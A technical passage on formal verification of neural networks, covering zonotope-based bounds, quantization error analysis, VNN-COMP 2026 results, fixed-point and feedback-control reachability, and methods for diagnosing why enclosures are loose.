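Splitting an unstable ReLU into an active and an inactive case removes its error. To prove that the first output in the example is at most 2, it is enough to check three cases: h₁ negative, h₁ positive and h₂ negative, and both positive. This procedure is called branch and bound. The number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU, so each case should be as easy to check as possible.

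In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) use the zonotope's symbols to shrink the input set after each split. The output zonotope keeps the input's symbols, so a condition on the output also constrains the input. In the paper's example, the first output is 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients of the two input generators, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. An output is therefore unsafe only if β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, which holds only in one corner of the square of coefficients. The program can discard the other seven eighths of the inputs.

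When fresh error symbols also affect the output, the program uses their worst-case values, so it never discards an unsafe input. It then passes the smaller set through the network again. More ReLUs are stable and the remaining errors are smaller, so the next round may discard more. In one of the paper's illustrations, no possible unsafe inputs remain after four rounds. If a set still overlaps the unsafe region, the same symbols identify an input worth testing as a counterexample.

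The method uses only matrix operations and doesn't need to solve linear programs, so a GPU can process many subproblems at once. Koller and colleagues implemented it in CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich.

### Bounding the difference between two runs

Some properties compare two runs of a network, or two versions of it. For example, engineers often quantize a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits, and then need to know how far its outputs can move. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, pass one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, then subtract the output zonotopes. They tested ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits and compared their results with those of a symbolic method from the verifier QEBVerif, which uses polyhedral bounds and tracks the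 difference between the networks. The table gives the average width of the error bounds, with the input radius in units of 1/256.

| Input radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

The constraints made the bounds 36% to 39% narrower at every radius, but they raised the average time from at most 3 ms to between 94 and 691 ms, depending on the radius. The symbolic method took between 422 and 660 ms. Over all 150 tests, the average widths were 361 for plain zonotopes, 230 for constrained ones and 145 for the symbolic method.

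As the radius grows from 3 to 26, the inputs become about 9 times as wide, but the plain zonotope's bound becomes about 480 times as wide. Most of this growth has little to do with quantization, since changing the number of bits at radius 19 moved both zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%. The two zonotopes have no symbols in common, so subtracting them adds their widths. Letting them share the input symbols barely changed the average, which suggests that the fresh errors from the activation functions cause most of the width.

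A differential zonotope avoids this by tracking the difference between the runs as a separate quantity. Suppose the input of a ReLU ranges over [−2, 2] in both runs, and the two values differ by at most 0.01. Enclosing the ReLU separately in each run gives two independent error terms of ±½, so the bound on the difference between the outputs is about ±1. But a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the true difference is at most 0.01.

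Athavale and colleagues apply this idea to global robustness, which requires that no two similar inputs anywhere in the input space receive different classifications, both with high confidence. The previous best method could handle about 15 ReLUs. Their verifier, TwoSafe, handled networks with 500 ReLUs, networks with six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 dimensions. Part of the progress comes from this definition, which is weaker than one that forbids any change of class between similar inputs.

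### Zonotope verifiers in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers, run on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion. The table lists the top six tools and one simple baseline.

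| Place | Tool | Main methods | Score | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | backward linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344 | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | zonotopes, star sets, α-CROWN-style bounds, branch and bound | 2,279 | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope, branch and bound | 1,814 | 1,586 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | logical search with abstraction | 1,726 | 1,639 |
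| 5 | NNV | star sets, zonotopes as a first filter | 1,150 | 1,028 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, splitting, input refinement | 1,056 | 878 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting | 665 | 544 |

Star sets resemble constrained zonotopes, with linear constraints on the coefficients. The organizers conclude that the best tools compute linear bounds on GPUs and combine them with branch and bound, as they did the year before. PyRAT and CORA are the clearest tests of zonotopes, and PyRAT proved about 80% as many properties as the winner. CORA scored lower partly because it was counted on only 13 benchmarks, compared with 24 for PyRAT and α,β-CROWN.

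Vibecheck, developed at Stony Brook University, came within 3% of the winner's score, but it combines zonotopes with so many other methods that we can't tell from its score how much the zonotopes contribute.

The baseline, SuperSimple, uses the same kind of linear bounds as the winner but proved just over a quarter as many properties. This is partly because it never splits a problem and partly because it ran on a machine without a GPU.

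## Bounding networks that are applied repeatedly

When a network's output feeds back into its input, the same layers are applied repeatedly, and an enclosure that is slightly too wide after one pass can be useless after fifty. This feedback occurs in networks whose output is the fixed point of an iteration, in networks that control a physical system, and in recurrent networks.

### Networks defined by a fixed point

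A deep equilibrium model has a single layer and applies it until the state stops changing. For an input x, the final state z satisfies

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b),

and a linear output layer turns z into class scores. In general, this equation can have several solutions or none. Monotone deep equilibrium models, or monDEQs, restrict W so that every input has exactly one. Simply repeating the layer may still diverge, so a solver mixes the old state s with the new one,

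s ← ReLU((1 − α)s + α(Ws + Ux + b)),

which converges if α is small enough.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with α = 0.1. For an input (x₁, x₂), each solver step multiplies the state by a matrix M with rows (0.5, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), adds the vector ((x₁ + x₂)/10, (x₂ − x₁)/10) and applies the ReLUs. For the input (0.2, 0.5), the state converges to about (0.123, 0.085). The network's output is the state's first coordinate minus its second, about 0.038, and a positive output means class 1. The task is to prove that the output stays positive when each input coordinate changes by up to 0.05.

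The usual analysis of a loop encloses every state the loop visits, including early ones that the solver later moves away from. In this example, that enclosure is too loose to prove the property, even with zonotopes. Müller and colleagues instead enclose only the fixed points. Let F be a sound version of one solver step, so that applying F to a set of states gives a set containing the next state for every state in the original set and every allowed input. Suppose that after some number of steps, the solver's states for all allowed inputs lie in a closed set S, and that F(S) lies inside S. Then all later states lie in F(S), and because the solver converges, so do the fixed points.

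Zonotopes can violate the condition on pairings. If S shares symbols with the input set, F covers only the matching pairs, and the argument fails. The program therefore gives S fresh symbols before it starts the test.

Once a set contains all the fixed points, further sound steps produce sets that also contain them, because the solver maps each fixed point to itself. The program can therefore keep iterating to tighten the set without testing containment again.

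In the example, S is a box of half-width 0.03 around the fixed point for (0.2, 0.5). One step gives half-widths of 0.6 · 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.028, so the new set lies inside S. The table shows the output range for S and for later sets.

| Enclosure of the fixed points | Output range |
|---|---|
| Starting box | [−0.022, 0.098] |
| Zonotope after one step | [−0.002, 0.078] |
| Zonotope after two steps | [0.008, 0.069] |
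| Exact set | [0.015, 0.062] |
| Boxing at every step, in the limit | [−0.012, 0.088] |

Two zonotope steps prove the property. The contraction here is strong enough for boxes to converge too, but they converge to a set that is too large, so boxing at every step never proves it.

The example also shows that a tight starting set can be a disadvantage. If the starting set is a single point, boxing gives half-widths of 0.01, 0.016, 0.0196 and so on, approaching 0.025 from below. Each box is larger than the one before, so none contains its successor. Müller and colleagues' verifier, Craft, therefore enlarges the set from time to time until it finds containment.

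### The CH-Zonotope

Containment is easy to test for boxes but hard for zonotopes. If the outer zonotope has more generators than dimensions, each of its points has many representations, and the test must check whether every point of the inner set has at least one with all coefficients between −1 and 1. This problem is co-NP-complete. An approximate test by Sadraddini and Tedrake solves a linear program instead, but its running time grows roughly with the sixth power of the dimension. In 40 dimensions, a single test took more than 500 seconds on average, and one robustness proof needs hundreds of tests.

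Müller and colleagues designed a shape that makes the test cheap. In p dimensions, their Containing-Hybrid-Zonotope, or CH-Zonotope, consists of all points

a + Aν + diag(b)η,

where a is the centre, A is an invertible p × p matrix, b contains the half-widths of a box, and the entries of ν and η range over [−1, 1]. It is the Minkowski sum of a parallelotope and a box, so it has up to 2p generators.

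Suppose first that there are no boxes and that the inner set has the same centre as the outer one and generator matrix A′. Multiplying both sets by A⁻¹ turns the outer parallelotope into the cube [−1, 1]ᵖ and the inner generators into the columns of A⁻¹A′. By the rule for interval hulls, the inner set fits into the cube exactly when every row of |A⁻¹A′| sums to at most 1. Because A is invertible, each inner generator can be written in only one way as a combination of A's columns, so no search over representations is needed.

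If the inner set has centre a′ and box half-widths b′, the outer box first covers as much as it can of the inner box and of the shift between the centres. In coordinate j, the uncovered part is

dⱼ = max(0, |a′ⱼ − aⱼ| + b′ⱼ − bⱼ).

The program treats these leftovers as extra generators and accepts if every row sum of |A⁻¹A′| plus the matching row sum of |A⁻¹diag(d)| is at most 1. Any containment the test accepts is true, but it can miss some because it never uses the outer box to cover the inner generators. If the number of generators is proportional to p, its running time grows with p³. In the 40-dimensional comparison, it was on average 1.8% less precise than the linear program and more than 10,000 times as fast.

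Solver steps do not preserve this form. A linear map tilts the sides of the box, so Craft has to move them into the generator matrix, which then has more than p columns. The ReLUs add errors along the axes, and these errors form a new box. Craft restores an invertible matrix by using the PCA reduction described earlier to enclose the generators in a rotated box with p generators. It leaves the new axis-parallel box unchanged. Craft does this reduction every three to five steps and tests each new set against the ten most recent reduced sets.

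### Results for fixed-point networks

The table shows Craft's results on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The attack column gives the number of images on which a strong attack found no error, which is the most that any verifier can prove robust.

| Network | Hidden units | Radius | Resisted attack | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 36 | 17 s |
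| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 80 | 26 | 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 80 | 68 | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 36 | 22 | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 32 | 29 | 41 s |

The best earlier method, SemiSDP, uses semidefinite programming and could handle at most 87 hidden units. On the 40-unit network at radius 0.05, it proved 18 images robust and took 196 seconds per image. At radius 0.01, SemiSDP and Craft both proved 98 images robust, but SemiSDP took 401 seconds per image and Craft took about one.

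Müller and colleagues then tested Craft with parts removed on an 87-unit network, where the full version proved 30 of 100 images robust. With boxes alone, it found containment for all 100 images but proved none robust. It also proved none when the final set had to lie inside its predecessor, which rules out the extra tightening steps. Without the deliberate enlargement, it found containment for only 50 images and proved 9 robust. Without the box part of the CH-Zonotope, it still proved 30 robust, but the solver's step parameter α had to lie in a much narrower range.

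Here, the solver's contraction mostly cancels the wrapping effect that regular reduction could otherwise bring back. On very small networks, one reduction followed by five solver steps left the volume roughly unchanged. When Müller and colleagues repeated Craft's computations with full zonotopes and no reduction, they never proved a property that Craft had missed. Reduction made the 40-unit computation almost five times as fast.

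The method also applies to ordinary numerical programs. For an iteration that computes square roots of numbers in [16, 25], Craft gave the range [3.89, 5.10], close to the exact [4, 5]. The standard loop analysis gave no upper bound. However, containment is not guaranteed, and the enclosures can diverge even when the solver converges for every input.

Wei and Kolter took the opposite approach in 2022. According to Müller and colleagues, they restrict the weights of a monDEQ further so that boxes become tight enough to verify larger and more accurate models. This resembles training ordinary networks with box bounds. On an unrestricted monDEQ, their method is the same as plain boxing.

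### How a feedback loop loses the link between state and action

A neural feedback system consists of a physical system, often called the plant, and a network that controls it. At each step, the network computes an action u from the current state x, and the plant moves to a new state that depends on x and u.

Suppose the new state is x + u and the controller computes u = −0.5x. The new state is then 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If x lies in [−1, 1], the action lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. A program that passes only this interval to the plant discards the dependence of u on x. It computes [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5], although the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. After ten steps the computed interval has half-width 57.7, compared with 0.001 for the true set.

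The law for linear steps explains this growth. The old state affects the new one directly, with factor 1, and through the controller, with factor −0.5. Boxing the action adds the absolute values of these factors instead of letting them cancel. A stabilizing controller relies on this cancellation to reduce deviations.

A better shape for the state enclosure does not help if the action is bounded by a box, because the box discards the action's dependence on the state. For a linear plant with matrix A and state enclosure X, the next enclosure is AX plus an independent set, so it is at least as wide as AX in every direction. If the plant is unstable without control, as an inverted pendulum is, the enclosure grows at least as fast as it would with the controller switched off.

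The program can keep the link by describing the action in terms of the state. Suppose its analysis of the network gives u = −0.5x + e, with e in [−0.1, 0.1]. The new state is 0.5x + e. A starting half-width of 1 shrinks to 0.6 after one step and toward 0.2 with further steps. If the program boxes the action instead, the half-width grows to 1.6 after one step and 69 after ten.

### Concrete and symbolic analysis

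Even a program that keeps the link within each step can lose information between steps. In concrete analysis, the program computes an interval for each state variable after every step and starts the next step from the resulting box. In symbolic analysis, it treats k steps as one long formula and computes intervals only at the end, which keeps the relations between the variables for k steps. Some researchers call the analysis one-shot if k covers the whole time horizon.

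In the earlier example, which rotates the state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.9, concrete analysis multiplies the width of the box by 1.62 every two steps, while symbolic analysis with k = 2 multiplies it by 0.81 because a 90-degree rotation maps boxes to boxes. A larger k is not always better in a long computation. With k = 3, the combined rotation is 135 degrees and the width grows by about 3% every three steps, but with k = 4 it shrinks again.

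The amount of computation that symbolic analysis requires is a larger problem. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) describes OvertPoly, which finds the bounds by mixed-integer programming. It encodes the network exactly, with one binary variable for each unstable ReLU, and bounds the plant's nonlinear functions above and below by surfaces made of flat pieces. It then solves two optimization problems per state variable to find the smallest and largest next values. Each additional symbolic step adds a copy of the network and the plant, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

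The paper varied k from 1 to 20 on a six-variable model of an aircraft's orientation. OVERTVerify, an earlier mixed-integer method, took more than three hours to compute at k = 3, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even at k = 20. But at k = 20, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller, because it describes the plant more precisely.

Another way to limit the computation is to use a small network. Generative motion planners, which produce robot trajectories from images or text, can have millions of parameters and are far too large for this kind of analysis. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) verify only a separate controller, with at most about 100 units, that keeps the robot close to a fixed trajectory from the planner. The formula for the closed loop stays small enough for one-shot analysis with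 linear bounds. The guarantee covers every starting state and disturbance within the given limits, but only for the planned trajectories that the program has checked.

### Keeping the link with polynomials

With Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes, the program still advances one step at a time, but the set it passes to the next step records how each variable depends on shared symbols. If x = α with α in [−1, 1], and the controller computes u = −0.5x + 0.1x², then u = −0.5α + 0.1α² and the new state x + u is 0.5α + 0.1α². The table compares three ways of passing the action to the plant.

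| Form of the action | Range of the new state |
|---|---|
| Interval | [−1.4, 1.6] |
| Affine form | [−0.5, 0.6] |
| Polynomial in α | [−0.4, 0.6] |

The last range is exact. The affine form gives a slightly wider one because it treats α² as independent of α.

The degree doubles with each step here, so the exact polynomial would have degree 1,024 after ten steps. Programs therefore drop high powers and bound the resulting error. A Taylor model collects these errors in its remainder interval. A polynomial zonotope has dependent generators, which are multiplied by powers and products of shared symbols, and independent generators, which each have their own symbol and can each store one of the errors. Later linear maps transform the independent generators exactly, whereas a Taylor model's remainder interval can wrap.

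The controller has to fit into this scheme too. According to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026), earlier programs that combined Taylor models with the verifier CROWN usually passed only intervals between the two. The paper's program, DiffReach, passes linear Taylor models in both directions. CROWN takes a box as input, so DiffReach writes the network's input as c + Az + r, where z and r range over boxes, and treats this formula as an extra first layer. It also makes CROWN use the same slope for its upper and lower bounds, so the result is one linear expression plus an interval, which is again a linear Taylor model.

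### Results for feedback loops

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify and with CORA, which used polynomial zonotopes. They used discrete-time versions of four benchmarks from the ARCH competition. Each entry gives the computing time and the volume of the final enclosure.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 steps (1 s) | 1.1 s, 0.053 | 0.7 s, 0.052 | 0.7 s, 1.8 |
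| Cruise control | 6 | 50 steps (5 s) | 12 s, 0.0134 | 111 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 684,000 |
| TORA, an actuated cart | 4 | 20 steps (2 s) | 562 s, 0.67 | 984 s, 0.64 | not proved, 603 |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 50 steps (10 s) | 3,941 s, 0.000016 | 16,348 s, 0.000010 | crashed |

OvertPoly and OVERTVerify used concrete analysis on the first three benchmarks and five symbolic runs of ten steps each on the car. CORA ran at the lowest precision that proved each property, so its volumes for the pendulum and cruise control are not the smallest it can compute. On cruise control, its set was about 50 million times as large as OVERTVerify's, or 19 times as wide per variable on average. CORA still proved the property, which depends on only three of the six variables.

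Retraining the controller can matter more than changing the verifier. For TORA, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new network of the same size to imitate a conventional controller that plans ahead. OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to 2, and the volume of the final set fell from 0.67 to 0.0018. Doubling the number of units per layer left the volume almost unchanged. A retrained controller for the car also took less time to analyse (1,165 seconds), but its final set was far larger, with a volume of 36.

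The program can sometimes shorten the forward computation by working backwards from the goal. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute a set of states that are certain to reach the goal within the last few steps. If the forward enclosure lies inside this set when those steps begin, the proof is complete. To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, the program instead computes a set that contains every state that could reach them and checks that the forward enclosure does not intersect it.

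For the 50-step car benchmark with retrained controllers, the program ran 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards. Proving both properties took 521 to 793 seconds, compared with 1,158 to 2,928 seconds for forward analysis alone. On TORA, the extra work made the proofs several times slower. On the aircraft model, FABRIC proved the avoidance property about 1.7 times as fast as forward analysis, but proving both properties took up to twice as long.

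DiffReach is much faster and handles more variables, though its sets are looser on some systems. It limits its Taylor models to linear terms and, optionally, products of those terms with time, so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. Shen and Chou tested it on a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. The computation took 0.2 seconds, and the position intervals were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Because simulations can miss extreme states, the intervals are on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones.

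A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The table gives the widths of the region that the end of the arm could reach after 100 steps (one second).

| Method | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

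Dividing the starting set into 512 pieces removed a little over half of the excess vertical width, but less than a third of the excess horizontal width.

Long horizons remain difficult even when the program keeps the link. Shen and Chou also analysed a single quadrotor with a neural controller over a horizon five times as long as in their main tests. The bounds became infinite on 42% of the test trajectories. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles reduced this to 24%. On the remaining trajectories, it lowered the median ratio of the enclosure's volume to the sampled volume from 18.6 to 6.2.

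### Chebyshev polynomials for wide sets

One cause of such failures is that a Taylor polynomial is accurate near its centre but can be very inaccurate elsewhere. When the enclosure becomes wide, the error term grows, which makes the next enclosure wider still. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial fitted to the whole interval, and leaves the rest of the polynomial-zonotope method unchanged.

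For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], a degree-10 Taylor polynomial gives an enclosure 30 million times as wide as the true range, and raising the degree widens the enclosure further. A degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

The difference comes from points in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. A Taylor series converges only within a disc around its centre that contains no such point. For this function the nearest ones are ±0.2i, so the series diverges beyond a distance of 0.2. Chebyshev approximation converges as long as none of these points lies on the interval, and it converges faster when they are farther away.

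Controllers often blend two modes with a sigmoid gate 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), where a smaller τ gives a sharper switch. The gate's poles nearest the switching point are at ±πτi. For τ = 0.1, no Taylor polynomial of any degree centred at the switching point can give accurate bounds on an interval of half-width greater than 0.314. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, but the required degree grows in proportion to the interval's width.

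In closed-loop tests, Xie and Alanwar's method kept useful bounds on some systems where the Taylor version diverged, and it proved specifications that the Taylor version had left undecided. The method makes no difference when the system's equations are already polynomials. In 280 paired runs on two such systems, both versions gave identical results.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state, for example by

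hₖ₊₁ = ReLU(Whₖ + Uxₖ + b).

A recurrent network is a dynamical system with the inputs as disturbances, so enclosing the hidden state in a box at each step can make the bounds grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if the effect of old inputs fades quickly. Zonotopes avoid this growth in the linear part, but long sequences need order reduction.

Unlike a fixed-point network, a recurrent network can receive a different input at every step, so the analysis needs a separate symbol for each step's input. For example, a single linear unit might follow hₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.5hₖ with inputs in [−1, 1]. If the input is constant, the state settles at x/1.5, which lies in [−0.67, 0.67]. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the state approaches values of 2 and −2. Reusing one input symbol for all steps would give the first range and miss reachable states outside it.

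The containment test is useful here too. If a set S contains the initial state, and one step maps S into itself for every allowed input, then S contains the hidden state after a sequence of any length. For the unit above, the smallest such interval is [−2, 2].

A learned model of a physical system is also applied repeatedly when it predicts several steps ahead from its own output, as the tank model in the next section does. Shen and Chou tested DiffReach, which passes a linear Taylor model from step to step, on a randomly initialized model of this kind with three hidden layers of 96 units, over ten steps and 128 starting sets. Applying CROWN to all the steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times as fast.

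## Finding out why a bound is loose and what to change

An enclosure can be wide because the reachable set is large, or because wrapping, the dependency problem, abstraction error or order reduction adds excess. A remedy for one cause often does nothing for the others. For example, raising the zonotope order does not help if most of the excess arises at the ReLUs. A few extra runs usually narrow down the cause. The table shows how the tightness ratio between interval hulls behaves when one cause dominates.

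| Main cause | After one step from a box | When the starting set shrinks | When the order rises | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real expansion | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 | system, starting set or specification |
| Wrapping | near 1, grows later | unchanged | unchanged | shape of the enclosure |
| Dependency problem in interval arithmetic | already high | unchanged | unchanged | formula, or affine arithmetic |
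| Abstraction error, smooth nonlinearity | often high | falls towards 1 | hardly changes | smaller pieces, tighter bounds on the nonlinearity |
| Order reduction | near 1, grows later | unchanged | falls | order or reduction method |

Several causes often act together, and each test can mislead.

### Sampling the reachable set

Simulation comes first because it takes little compute and can end the search. The program simulates trajectories from random starting states and disturbances, then divides the size of the enclosure by the size of the smallest box around the simulated states. If any trajectory violates the specification, the system does not meet it, and no tighter enclosure can prove that it does.

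The simulated states all belong to the reachable set, so the sampled ratio is never smaller than the true ratio. A value near 1 therefore shows that the enclosure is tight and that its growth comes from the reachable set itself, like the growth that remained in Kühn's Lorenz test. A high value may only mean that the samples missed the extremes.

In high dimensions, random samples miss the extremes of the output by a wide margin. Suppose n inputs vary independently in [−1, 1] and the output is their sum, which can reach n. Among 100,000 random samples, the largest sum is typically about 1.99 for n = 2, 7.2 for n = 10 and 25 for n = 100. With 100 inputs, even an exact enclosure would look four times too wide compared with the samples.

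A linear function takes its extreme values at corners of the box, so the corners are worth testing too, but a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) tests every corner for up to 12 inputs and only the lowest and highest corners beyond that. With many inputs, a gradient search for extreme outputs, as in adversarial attacks, works better.

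The measure of size also matters. For systems that preserve volume, Neumaier uses the volume of the enclosing box as an indicator of wrapping, since any growth in volume must be excess. In other systems, a set can become long and thin while its volume shrinks, so the growth shows up in the half-widths but not in the volume. If each step doubles one side of a rectangle and divides the other by ten, after ten steps the area is about ten million times smaller, but the rectangle is 1,024 times as long.

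Neumaier also derives a limit on the excess that needs no samples. Suppose f(x) lies in a + b(x − z) for every x in an interval X with centre z, where a and b are intervals. Evaluating this expression over X with interval arithmetic gives an enclosure of the range of f. The half-width of the enclosure exceeds that of the true range by at most twice the half-width of a, plus twice the product of the half-widths of b and X.

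The earlier example x(10 − x) equals 24 + (6 − x)(x − 4). On [3, 5] the factor 6 − x lies in [1, 3], so the enclosure is [21, 27], with half-width 3. This exceeds the true half-width by at most 2 · 1 · 1 = 2, so the true half-width is at least 1 and the ratio of the two is at most 3. The actual ratio is 1.5. On [3.9, 4.1] the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.11. If the limit is too high, Neumaier suggests repeating the calculation with a polynomial one degree higher, and stopping when another degree no longer improves the result by a factor of about two.

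### Shrinking the starting set

For the next test, the program halves all the starting half-widths and disturbance bounds and recomputes the ratio. As shown earlier, the ratio due to wrapping in a linear system stays the same. So does the ratio due to order reduction, because Girard's rule selects the same generators at every scale.

For nonlinear functions, the result depends on what Neumaier calls the approximation order. A method has order s if the excess width on a box of width h is at most a constant times hˢ. Interval arithmetic generally has order 1, so its ratio in the earlier x(10 − x) example stayed the same on the smaller interval. Affine arithmetic has order 2, so its ratio fell.

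Three sizes of starting set are enough to estimate how much each kind of error contributes. Suppose the ratio is 3.0 for the full set, 2.2 for half the size and 1.8 for a quarter. The drop halves from 0.8 to 0.4, and if it keeps halving, the ratio approaches 1.4. Of the original excess of 2.0, about 1.6 then comes from smooth nonlinearities and the remaining 0.4 from wrapping, order reduction or the dependency problem. Bounding a single step helps identify the dependency problem, because wrapping and order reduction need several steps to build up.

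The test can fail if the centre of the set is a special point. For x in [−h, h], the affine rule used earlier encloses x² in [−h², h²], although the true range is [0, h²]. The enclosure is twice as wide as the true range however small h is, because the function is flat at 0 and its true range shrinks with the square of h. Shrinking the set also leaves the ratio of widths unchanged for an unstable ReLU whose bend lies exactly at the centre, as in the earlier network without biases. The test is therefore worth repeating around a different centre.

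Shrinking the initial set can also change the outcome abruptly over many steps. For example, if the half-width r of an enclosure becomes 0.5r + r² at each step, the first term is the true contraction and the second is abstraction error. Starting from r = 0.4, the enclosure shrinks toward a point, but starting from r = 0.6, its half-width exceeds 80 after seven steps. The threshold is r = 0.5, where the error cancels the contraction. If a blow-up disappears below a certain starting size, the cause is therefore probably nonlinear.

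### Changing one setting at a time

As an earlier section explained, raising the order tests whether order reduction is making the bound loose. A running program can also record a limit on the error of each reduction. Wetzlinger and colleagues prove two limits on how far boxing some generators moves the boundary. The first is the sum of the boxed generators' lengths. The second is twice the length of the vector obtained by setting each boxed generator's largest entry to zero and adding the absolute values of the results entry by entry. For the generators boxed in the earlier example of Girard's rule, (4, 0.1), (0.2, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), the first limit is 5.7 and the second is 1.3. The second is tighter in most reachability computations, where many generators are nearly parallel to an axis.

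For differential equations, changing the time step can also help show why a bound is loose. Wetzlinger and colleagues split the abstraction error into a part that vanishes as the step shrinks and a part that depends on the width of the set. Smaller steps remove only the first part, and they require more order reductions, which can make the final set larger. If halving the step tightens the bound, the step was too long. If nothing changes, the width of the set is probably the problem, and splitting the set may help. If the bound gets looser, the likely cause is order reduction or boxing.

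The excess may also come from a short part of the run. In an algal bloom model with three state variables, the trajectories turn sharply at around 11 seconds. An adaptive program by Wetzlinger and colleagues shortened its time step to about 0.012 seconds there and raised the order to 20. It then lengthened the step to as much as 0.4 seconds and lowered the order. Plotting the ratio against time shows where extra precision is needed.

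A program can test for information lost between steps by bounding several steps jointly, as in symbolic analysis. If the joint bound is much tighter, the looseness came from wrapping or from a lost link between state and action. Akinwande and colleagues keep the joint problem small by using dependency graphs to leave out parts of the model that cannot affect the variable being bounded.

Treating some of the ReLUs exactly is a more direct test for abstraction error. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a hybrid-zonotope method with an adjustable limit on complexity. The result is exact once the limit reaches the total number of unstable ReLUs over all steps. If raising the limit tightens the bound, the approximated ReLUs were causing some of the looseness.

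### What splitting costs

Splitting the starting set applies the shrink test to every part of it and combines the results. Dividing each of n coordinates into N parts gives Nⁿ pieces. Reducing the excess 100-fold takes N = 100 if the excess is proportional to the width of a piece, as with wrapping, but only N = 10 if it is proportional to the square of the width.

| Coordinates split | Pieces, excess proportional to width | Pieces, excess proportional to width squared |
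|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1 million |

It therefore makes sense to reduce wrapping first, by changing the shape of the sets, and then to split sets only to reduce the abstraction error that remains. Most problems do not need equal cuts in every coordinate. Halving the range of one coordinate at a time shows which coordinates matter, and after each cut only the pieces that still fail the safety check need further cuts.

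Even this selective splitting can stall when the specification holds by a narrow margin. Neumaier describes the same difficulty in searches for the minimum of a function, where the program cannot discard pieces close to the minimum. With a method of order 2, the number of such pieces hardly depends on their size but grows exponentially with the dimension. With a method of lower order, the number also grows as the pieces get smaller. Tightening the bounds on each piece can then save more time than processing each piece faster.

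For ReLU networks, splitting can also leave so few unstable ReLUs in each piece that a program can analyse the pieces exactly.

### Why looseness is hard to measure exactly

Suppose a program computes the exact zonotope Z without reduction and a larger zonotope E with reduction. A natural measure of E's looseness is the smallest factor s for which sZ contains E. Both sets are known, so finding s requires no sampling, but it is at least as hard as deciding whether one zonotope contains another.

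To see why, let A and B be any two zonotopes that contain the origin, and let Z = B and E = A ⊕ B. Then E contains Z. Since 2B = B ⊕ B, the set 2Z contains E exactly when B contains A. A program that could always tell whether an enclosure is at most twice too large could therefore tell whether B contains A for any such pair.

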